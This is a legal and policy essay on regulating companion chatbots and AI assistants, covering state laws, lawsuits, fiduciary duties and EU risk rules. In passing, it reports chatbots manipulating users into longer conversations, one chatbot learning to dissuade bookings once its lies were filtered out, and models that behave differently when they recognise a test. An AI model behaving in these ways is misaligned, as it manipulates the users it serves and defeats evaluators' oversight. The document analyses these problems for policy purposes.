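Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B, and she need not wait for a complaint or an injury. She can ask a court to stop the unlawful practice and order the company to refund customers, give up its profits from the practice, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Her office helped write the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, and that may explain why many violations would be easy to prove.

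The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not define a violation. Suppose 1,000 children each receive ten guilt-tripping goodbye messages. The maximum is $25,000 if a court counts the feature once, $25 million if it counts each child, and $250 million if it counts each message. The definition covers features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, so one bad reply might be enough. The Business Council (2026), which lobbies for employers in the state, objected that an earlier version imposed strict liability (liability without fault) on conduct that deceives nobody.

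### California regulates the process

California's first law on these products, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), was much milder. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

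SB 243 does not prohibit the chatbot from claiming that it will be miserable. But unlike S9051B, the law gives injured people a right to sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's provisions for minors with a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Most of its duties begin in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, publish a safety policy and submit to independent audits. Memory across conversations and push notifications must be off by default for children. The default limits are one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, which parents can change (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). SB 243 did not require operators to give a child even a reminder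 after two hours and fifty minutes of conversation.

California keeps the idea of harm that New York dropped. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, these harms include severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". California generally requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, so a company that tested its chatbot, found guilt-laden goodbyes and removed nearly all of them would have a good defence there. In New York it might still owe a penalty for those that remained. A company that did no testing, but whose chatbot happened to do nothing prohibited, would comply in New York and break the law in California.

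### The common pattern in twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, though most take effect only in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that all twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also added special protection for minors. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York. New York's 2025 law covers users of every age, and the state has since added protection for minors with S9051B.

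These laws usually protect minors by requiring companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional dependence and designs that maximise use, such as points and rewards. Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot *is capable of* certain harmful interactions. Disputes under this rule are therefore about what the company could have found out by testing the chatbot, rather than what the chatbot wrote.

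Disclosure is the most widespread of these duties and probably the least useful against manipulation. The widow who tried to cancel her companion app knew that its character was a program but was still attached to it. Crisis protocols address a much graver danger, but they take effect only when a user expresses distress, so a chatbot could make someone dependent on it over months without triggering one.

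### China's draft rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft combined broad bans with precise duties. It banned emotional manipulation that damages users' dignity or mental health, without closely defining such manipulation, and barred providers from making psychological control, dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal. The precise duties included reminding users to pause after two hours of continuous use and having a human operator take over when a user expressly threatens suicide. Binding rules may differ from the draft.

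Two provisions in the draft went further than the American laws. Services had to let users leave easily and without obstruction, which would have helped both the widow and the fifteen-year-old. Services also could not imitate the relatives of elderly users. But the draft also banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and a regulator with all these powers can decide which influences people encounter as well as protect them from a chatbot's influence.

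### What the lawsuits have established

Courts have so far established little about companion chatbots, despite the number of lawsuits. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked to the app's characters for months, died by suicide. She mainly argued product liability, alleging that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. She also alleged negligence and deceptive trade practices.

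In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The decision therefore established that a family can bring a product liability claim over a chatbot's design, but not that this chatbot caused a death. Character.AI and Google settled that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths, and the public learned less about the companies' internal records than it might have from a trial.

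Causation will be just as hard to prove in the case against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old after whom Adam's Law is named. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Even with every message in evidence, they have to connect what the chatbot wrote to a death that may have had several causes. Under a feature list, a state seeking a penalty doesn't have to prove that connection, since output promoting suicide is a violation whatever happened next, but a family seeking compensation still does.

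In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given users inadequate information about the processing and had no effective age checks. The authority could establish all this from the company's documents and sign-up process. It did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone, though the lack of effective age checks exposed children to whatever the chatbot wrote.

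In January 2025, advocacy groups alleged in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Replika's advertising misled people about its benefits and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The groups were requesting an investigation, and their complaint does not establish that the allegations are true.

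States use similar laws of their own. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that Kentucky's attorney general has filed the first state lawsuit against a companion-chatbot company. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If the states win on deception, the result would matter for adults, whom the newer chatbot laws mostly leave out.

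### Free speech

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B's vague language raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The objection is strongest against the ban on opinions, because American courts are usually very suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

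Defenders can reply that the law regulates the design of a product. The judge in Garcia's case gave them some support by declining, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. But Garcia complained about a design that allegedly made her son dependent, while S9051B restricts what a chatbot's sentences may suggest. A court might well accept the restrictions on sexual material and promoting self-harm but reject the one on opinions. Under the law, if a court strikes out one part, the rest stays in force.

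Vagueness is a separate difficulty. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks, in Levy's report, "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One of the organisation's examples is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be flattery or what a frightened child needs to read. The attorney general can clarify such cases in regulations, but in the meantime companies will probably make their chatbots colder to be safe.

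### Age checks and privacy

New York requires adults to prove they are adults, in order to protect children. In its memorandum on the earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council objects that this amounts to universal age verification. It adds that poorer pupils, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose the most if companies withdrew or restricted their products.

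The duty to delete data and the option without identification partly address the privacy objection. California's system may address more of it. A phone's operating system will record the user's age during account setup and pass on only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so the chatbot company need not see the user's face or passport. This works less well in a web browser, where companies will need other methods.

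Age checks will also misjudge adults more often than minors, because companies have a reason to make the checks too strict. Mistaking a minor for an adult risks a lawsuit, while mistaking an adult for a minor only annoys the adult. The tutoring objection is easier to answer, since a chatbot can explain fractions without claiming to like the pupil. The objection is more convincing against the limits on memory, because a good tutor remembers what a pupil found difficult last week.

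### A patchwork of state laws

Legislators introduced nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Small companies will struggle most with the differences between states' definitions, since each state's definitions need separate legal advice.

Some of the differences are easy to manage. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy both California and Colorado. Others are harder. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon call for crisis protocols that escalate when a user shows repeated signs of danger, while New York restricts the use of what a minor revealed in an earlier session. A company could run different versions in different states, but a single national version would have to reconcile these rules.

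A federal law would end the differences between state laws, but Congress has done little, and a weak federal law that overrode the states could leave children less protected. The differences are also useful while nobody knows which technique works. If New York's outright bans reduce dependence among teenagers no more than California's audits do, other states can copy whichever costs less.

### Adults

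S9051B would not protect the widow once she had passed an age check. The character could then plead with her as often as its owner liked, subject to ordinary consumer law. One defence of this is that adults may choose a companion that pretends to love them. Many evidently enjoy one, and banning simulated affection for everyone would take away a product they knowingly chose.

That argument does not justify every feature on the list. A user may want a character that seems fond of her but not one that obstructs her when she tries to cancel, and starting a conversation is not evidence that she agreed to be kept in it. Legislators could let adults decide for themselves about simulated affection and still require, as China's draft did, that anyone can leave without obstruction.

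### When designs change

S9051B's list of restricted features was written in 2026 and describes the chatbots of that year. In the study of companion-app farewells, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them. S9051B does not clearly restrict such hints, because they need not express a feeling or claim a relationship. The law also does not mention a counter showing that a girl has chatted for forty days in a row, or a chatbot that recommends a skin cream without revealing that the manufacturer pays for the recommendation.

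The attorney general can add features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. She could probably add the undisclosed payment, and perhaps the hints that lead to nothing. She probably could not add the counter, because it is accurate and does not simulate companionship, so the legislature would have to amend the law to cover it.

Training may produce ways around the rules faster than regulators can ban them. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, if a company trains its chatbot to avoid the twelve features but still rewards it for long conversations, the chatbot could learn other ways to keep users talking without anyone planning it.

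The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would leave fewer such gaps because it combines a blacklist with a general ban. New York could add a similar general clause, or a duty of loyalty to the user, but it would then have to argue in court about what makes an influence wrong, a question its list lets it avoid.

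## Legal duties based on power

Under a duty of loyalty, courts would still have to argue about what is good for a chatbot's users, but nobody would have to show how a particular message affected a particular person. Trustees, lawyers and company directors already owe such duties and are called *fiduciaries*. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a business from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because her own interest influenced a decision she was making for someone else.

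Lawmakers can base duties on other kinds of power, such as the number of people a company reaches or its ability to change a product after selling it. An authority then has to prove that the company has that power and has failed to meet the duties based on it.

### Loyalty to users

The legal scholar Jack Balkin introduced the idea of an *information fiduciary* in 2014, and Balkin (2015) developed it as a way to restrain online businesses without violating the First Amendment. People depend on digital companies that collect data about them and use it to predict and control their behavior. Balkin (2020) therefore argues in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that these companies should owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty. A company would be allowed to share users' data only with others legally bound by the same duties.

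In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) argue that a company would owe people a duty of loyalty when it invites their trust and controls their data and what they experience online, and when they expose their vulnerabilities in the belief that doing so will not harm them. The duty would bar the company from designing its tools or using data in ways that conflict with these people's best interests.

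Loyalty can also mean obedience. A lawyer has to follow her client's wishes even when she thinks he is making a mistake, whereas the trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy him a sports car and spend the money on his education. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty for digital companies, because most users know much less than the company does. Their main rule is a ban on designing against the user, so an AI assistant could still follow its user's shopping instructions, as most adults would want. It could buy her the cheap vacuum cleaner she asked for, but its provider could not build it to talk her into the expensive one.

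### An assistant that shops and advises

The shop's chatbot in the vacuum cleaner example probably owes the customer no loyalty, because she can expect a shop to promote its own goods. Suppose she instead asks an assistant to buy a vacuum cleaner for her. She has used this assistant every day for a year, and it has information about her budget and her worries about the baby. Its provider earns $15 whenever the assistant buys a particular brand. The assistant buys that brand, which suits her as well as any other.

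She has no case under the EU's AI Act because she has suffered no significant harm. If the provider owed her a duty of loyalty, the secret commission could be enough to give her a case. Courts can order disloyal fiduciaries to give up their profits, so the provider might owe $30 million on two million such purchases, even if no customer lost money.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a similar case, in which a platform instructs its agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. It argues that this would breach the duty of loyalty that human agents have under agency law, the law on acting for someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives other examples of AI agents failing to act in a user's interests, such as using the user's confidential information for personalised marketing or to train new models. However, a chatbot currently has no fiduciary duty to its user, according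 to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026).

Power over someone is not enough to create such a duty. Employers, for example, have great power over their workers but are not their fiduciaries. Lange argues that the company must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and that it can do so through a product's design, whatever its terms of service say. The undertaking is stronger if the company built the assistant for advice or companionship, invites people to confide in it, and intends them to keep using it. By this test, a companion app easily qualifies, as does a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, but a tool for a single task probably does not.

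This test could lead a company to avoid the duty by making its assistant colder and more forgetful, even if its users would have been better off with a warm assistant and a loyal company.

Supporters of a duty of loyalty also disagree about how a company should handle a conflict of interest. Erickson's main remedy is disclosure. A chatbot asked about business loans would have to reveal that payday lenders had funded its platform, and Grok, asked about Elon Musk, could remind the user that he owns it. If the conflict were harmful enough, the chatbot could decline to answer. Disclosure is easy, but in the bookshop experiment it made no reliable difference to what readers chose.

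Lange sets a stricter order, in which the company must first eliminate the conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must *neutralise* the conflict, which means preventing it from affecting decisions about users. For example, the company could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour. If neutralising the conflict also fails, the company must stop the activity. Lange thinks neutralising is harder with chatbots than in finance. A bank can separate an adviser's pay from the products she recommends, but if a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, its commercial interest has shaped the advice itself.

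Training on feedback is not always disloyal. Ratings are an imperfect measure of what helps users, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because that would reduce engagement. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, so the incident looks like carelessness, but keeping the update because people chatted for longer would have been disloyal.

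Lange derives three further duties from the same relationship. *Care* requires the company to look for harm that builds up over months, which a user reading one reply at a time may not notice. *Candour* requires it to warn people before it substantially changes an assistant they rely on, and *good faith* limits the purposes for which it may make such changes. Lange acknowledges that the duty of care gives the company more power over users, because it has to watch them more closely to detect what they cannot see.

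### Bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026

LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* treats Balkin's idea of the information fiduciary as a model for legislation rather than for common law, the law that judges develop case by case. When the paper appeared, no court had recognised an information fiduciary under common law.

North Carolina has come closest to copying the model for chatbots. Senator Burgin introduced a bill in March 2025, according to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). It would have required chatbots to put users' best interests first. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee a year later. Burgin tried again in May 2026 with North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026). Senator Batch's separate proposal, North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House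 Bill 301* (2026), would also establish a duty of loyalty for chatbots.

Senate Bill 963 would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. It would add narrower duties on matters such as personalisation, data collection and influence, much as *Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) recommended. The duty on influence would forbid designs that influence users towards results against their best interests. The state would not have to prove that the influence was hidden or intended, or that it bypassed anyone's reasoning.

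The bill would protect adults as well as children. A companion app's owner would have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' psychological well-being before its interest in keeping them. New York's law does not cover the widow who tried to cancel her companion app, but this bill would help her. It might also threaten the product she chose, because preventing dependence might require the app to discourage her from talking to it every evening.

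The bill's definition of best interests is also weak. It covers interests affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labour or attention. A judge could use it to identify which interests count, but not to decide whether an hour with the character serves them. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), Hartzog and Richards respond to the objection that a general duty is vague by proposing specific rules alongside it. This is a good answer where the specific rules are precise, but the bill's rule on influence refers back to best interests and so depends on the same weak definition.

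The bill would apply to any company with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States for at least half the year. A two-person start-up could therefore owe its users the same duty of loyalty as OpenAI. That makes more sense if the duty comes from users' trust, which can be as deep in a small app as in a large one, than if the aim is to restrain the most powerful companies.

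*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers a model law made up largely of precise rules. A company could not sell users' conversations or use them to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. It could infer a user's emotional weaknesses only as far as the user had expressly asked, or for safety or legal compliance. It would also have to assess the risk of emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the assessment at least every three months.

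The advertising rule would prohibit OpenAI's practice of matching advertisements to the topic of a conversation. It would probably also prohibit the secret commission on the vacuum cleaner, because the model law counts any paid promotion as an advertisement and the assistant would have used her conversation to choose it. A regulator could establish both facts from contracts and computer records, without deciding what was best for anyone. Because the rule is so precise, it would still allow a company to show everyone the same advertisement, however bad the product.

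### Shareholders and concentrated power

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. In their summary, *Symposium*, they add that Facebook has little reason to put its users first when only advertisers pay it. They also doubt the comparison with doctors, because a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends.

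Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that Khan and Pozen confuse the company with its directors. The company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Goldman Sachs already works this way when it acts as an investment adviser. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so once the law forbids secret commissions, directors cannot defend such commissions by pointing to the share price. Tuch adds that a company's strong self-interest is no reason to exempt it from a fiduciary duty, because such duties exist to restrain self-interest.

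Tuch's reply seems right about corporate law. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires directors to make sure that the company's use of data does not expose it to foreseeable legal risks. But directors owe this duty to the company, so it does not give users a claim of their own, though it may protect them indirectly if mistreating them is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

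Some of Khan and Pozen's objections apply less strongly to AI assistants than to Facebook. An assistant gives individual advice and often needs personal information to do so. Many users pay for it, so the company has a commercial reason to please them as well as its advertisers.

Their objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. They fear that calling companies fiduciaries would encourage complacency and distract legislators from the companies' size and business models. Balkin replies that the duty does not replace competition law and that reformers should pursue both. Tuch leaves open how well a duty of loyalty would work compared with other reforms. Lange restricts the duty to extended relationships with AI assistants and also presents it as an addition to competition policy.

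Even perfect loyalty to each user would leave one company advising a billion people. It would also do little about an AI system that shifts every voter by half a percentage point, because that complaint is the public's rather than any one user's.

### An explanation owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern have a duty of explanation, owed mainly to the public. *Governing* here means setting, carrying out and enforcing an institution's rules. Governments do this when they use software to allocate benefits, and social media companies do it when they decide which posts to remove. Lazar holds that such power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether its holders have a right to it and are using it properly.

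Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by lottery, using a computer that keeps no record of the results. A stranger orders a resident to pick up some rubbish and claims to be a constable. He is telling the truth, but nobody can confirm it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know who has it.

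The person affected by a decision may also deserve an explanation, but Lazar thinks the public's claim comes first. Suppose a platform removes a man's post under a secret rule, and the post was a fraud that any fair rule would have banned. He has little to complain about, but everyone else can still object that the platform is governing them by a rule they cannot see or challenge. A duty to the public also covers cases in which no single decision matters much, such as the order of posts in a feed. In those cases, the company would explain the system as a whole rather than millions of separate rankings.

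This does not require everyone to understand a neural network. Lazar asks for information about how people have set up and used a system:

- which rules it applies, and whether the software has changed them
- what data it relies on, and whether that data is appropriate
- whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decision
- who made the choices that led to the result, and who authorised them to do so

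Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why the rules matter. The government used software that averaged people's incomes to find those who had received too much in benefits. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, and the government sends her a demand for money she does not owe. To explain this error, someone needs the power to make the government reveal the averaging rule, but does not need any knowledge of machine learning.

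For a chatbot that a billion people consult, a similar explanation might include its standing instructions, the payments that affect its recommendations, its results on tests of political slant, and a record of who approved each change. Lazar welcomes Anthropic's publication of Claude's constitution but notes that outsiders still cannot tell how the model applies it. Publishing Grok's instructions did not prevent its antisemitic posts two months later, so an explanation also has to cover how a company tests and approves changes.

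Companies may object that publishing such details would help people cheat. Spammers could use a search engine's ranking formula to push their pages to the top. Lazar replies that a company can meet its duty to the public by explaining the system in confidence to the public's representatives, as armed forces do with secret operations. This is reasonable if the representatives are independent and have expert staff. Otherwise, citizens have to trust people who may understand the system little better than they do.

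A company could also argue that its users agreed to its terms. Lazar answers that consent counts for little when the only alternative is to give up much of the digital world, and that users cannot consent on behalf of others whom the system affects. His reply is convincing for a dominant search engine but hardly for the shop's chatbot. A chatbot advising one shopper barely governs anyone, so the duty should be correspondingly light.

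Explanation may become less useful as AI systems become more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. The obstacle to explaining COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, is a trade secret that a court could order the company to reveal. The newest models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, and Rost argues that even full access to their internal numbers does not solve this. Rost rated all six cases alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, published test results will become less reliable, but records of who changed a system, and on whose authority, will remain useful.

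Explanation also does not give anyone the right to govern. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that algorithms performing public functions need authorisation from the people they govern to be legitimate, and that procedural safeguards cannot replace it. They would let bodies such as tenants' councils and tribal governments refuse such systems, so a council could stop a system even if its owner had explained it perfectly. Lazar agrees that authority needs democratic authorisation, and treats explanation as a condition for it.

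### Risk duties that depend on reach

European law already bases some duties on a company's reach. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the *systemic risks* of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, children and people's mental health. Companies must examine how their recommender systems and advertising contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as testing and changing the recommender system. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

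An authority that enforces these articles can act when a company ignored a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, without having to identify a voter who was manipulated. This suits a case like X's feed, where nobody has shown that anyone planned the effect on users' opinions. A company in that position would have to investigate the effect and consider changing the feed.

The main weakness is that each company is the first to assess its own risks and pays its own auditors. The requirement to take "reasonable" measures also leaves room for a company to do little. The articles cover a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine. A chatbot that searches the web for its answers fits the search engine category much better than a companion app does.

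The AI Act has separate rules for the models behind chatbots. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten million billion billion). A voluntary *code of practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how these providers can comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

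The code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Providers must consider this risk before release, so the duty applies even if there is no victim and no deployer has bad intentions. This goes further than the ban in Article 5.

A provider's findings depend heavily on its tests. Google DeepMind's experiment on public policy suggests that counting manipulative tactics would be a poor guide to a model's effect on people. Such a count would also miss persuasion that works by presenting a large number of facts. A useful assessment therefore has to measure changes in people's beliefs as well as what the model writes.

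The threshold for training is also a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. A campaign could give millions of people a persuasive model small enough to run on a laptop, like the one in the British study, without crossing the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model, partly based on how many users it has, but it would first have to know about it.

### Responsibility through continuing control

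Companies can also be responsible because they keep control of a chatbot after releasing it. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by philosophers at Oxford and elsewhere, treats talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with a fictional character and compares it with reading novels and playing video games. Its title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel that some people blamed for a series of suicides. Unlike Goethe, who could not see how readers were responding or rewrite their copies, a chatbot company can monitor its users' conversations and change the character overnight.

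The paper concludes that companies are morally responsible for harm that results from the use of their chatbots, even though they cannot perfectly control what the chatbots write. A company may not know in advance which sentence its model will produce, but it can find out whether the model often encourages people to stop taking their medicine, and it can retrain or withdraw the model if so.

The conclusion would need a limit if it became a legal rule, because a company can hardly prevent harm that no reasonable monitoring would have revealed. A fairer rule would hold the company responsible for harm it could have detected and corrected, which is close to Lange's duty of care. A family would not have to prove that anyone designed the chatbot to manipulate, but they would still have to prove that it contributed to the harm, which is the most difficult point in the lawsuits against Character.AI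 and OpenAI.

Basing responsibility on control may tempt companies to give up control. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the copies, and one that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them will not see warning signs in them. Encryption protects users' privacy, so the law should not simply punish it. A court could ask whether the company had a good reason to give up control, and whether it tested the product more thoroughly because it could not fix the product later.

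### Changing who has the power

All the duties described so far govern how the company behaves but leave it in charge. Structural remedies would reduce its power or make users less dependent on it.

One duty is to let users choose how a system ranks what they see. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not profile the user. This gives people a real choice, but the experiment on X suggests that it may come too late for those who have long used the algorithm. It also helps only those who suspect that something is wrong.

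Another is to let people take their data elsewhere. A user who has confided in an assistant for a year may stay with it because a competitor's assistant would have no information about her. EU data protection law lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided, but this may not include the chatbot's replies. The model law by Winters and colleagues would cover the whole conversation. Moving the conversation could help the woman with the shopping assistant more than the widow, who is attached to a particular character that another company might not be able to reproduce.

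Portability also risks giving a careless competitor a year of someone's secrets. Balkin's proposal deals with this by requiring companies to work with other companies' applications only if those applications accept the same fiduciary duties. He would let American platforms keep their legal immunity for what users post if they accept these duties and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms. AI companies may have less reason to accept this offer, since it is doubtful that the immunity covers what their own chatbots write.

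Competition authorities can block mergers, stop dominant companies from excluding rivals, and sometimes break companies up. For example, they could prevent the owner of the leading assistant from buying the largest online shop. This would remove a conflict of interest that a duty of loyalty could only limit. Khan and Pozen think such measures address the source of the problem, but Balkin warns that competition policy alone may make threats to privacy worse. If companion apps compete for the same lonely people, the app whose characters plead most effectively may attract the most users.

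Governments could also fund AI assistants that don't earn money from sales. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and use. A public assistant built on such a model could recommend a vacuum cleaner without earning a commission. It would also give the state a way to influence what citizens believe, so it would need the same independence from ministers that good public broadcasters have. A public model that is much weaker than the commercial ones will not take many users from them.

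### The duties compared

| Concept relied on | What an authority or claimant must prove | Who bears the duty | What it demands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Users entrusted themselves to the company, and it acted against their interests or under a forbidden conflict | The company that controls the assistant's design | Remove or neutralise the conflict, or stop the activity | Leaves concentrated power and effects on the public largely untouched |
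| Explanation | Someone governs people through a system that the public cannot check | Whoever makes and enforces the rules, public or private | Reveal the rules, the data, the people responsible and their authority | A well-explained system may still lack any right to govern |
| Reach (Digital Services Act) | The service has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its owner assessed or reduced the risks inadequately | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess risks every year, reduce them and submit to audits | The company makes the first judgement of its own risks |
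| Systemic risk (AI Act and code of practice) | The model is powerful enough to qualify, and its provider assessed or reduced the risks inadequately | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Consider harmful manipulation before release and reduce the risk | Computing power is a poor measure of persuasion or reach |
| Continuing control | The chatbot contributed to harm that the company could have detected and corrected | The company that can monitor and change the chatbot | Watch for harm, then repair or withdraw the product | Causation is hard to prove, and companies may give up control to avoid blame |
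| Dependence on a platform | The service falls under the rules on choice or portability | Large platforms, or all chatbot providers under the model law | Offer a feed without profiling, or hand over the user's data | Helps only people who decide to switch |
| Market dominance | The company abuses its dominance, or a merger would harm competition | Dominant or merging companies | Stop the abuse, abandon the merger or sell part of the business | Rivals may compete by manipulating people more effectively |
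| Public provision | Nothing, since the government acts by spending money | The state | Fund an independent alternative | The state gains influence over what people believe |
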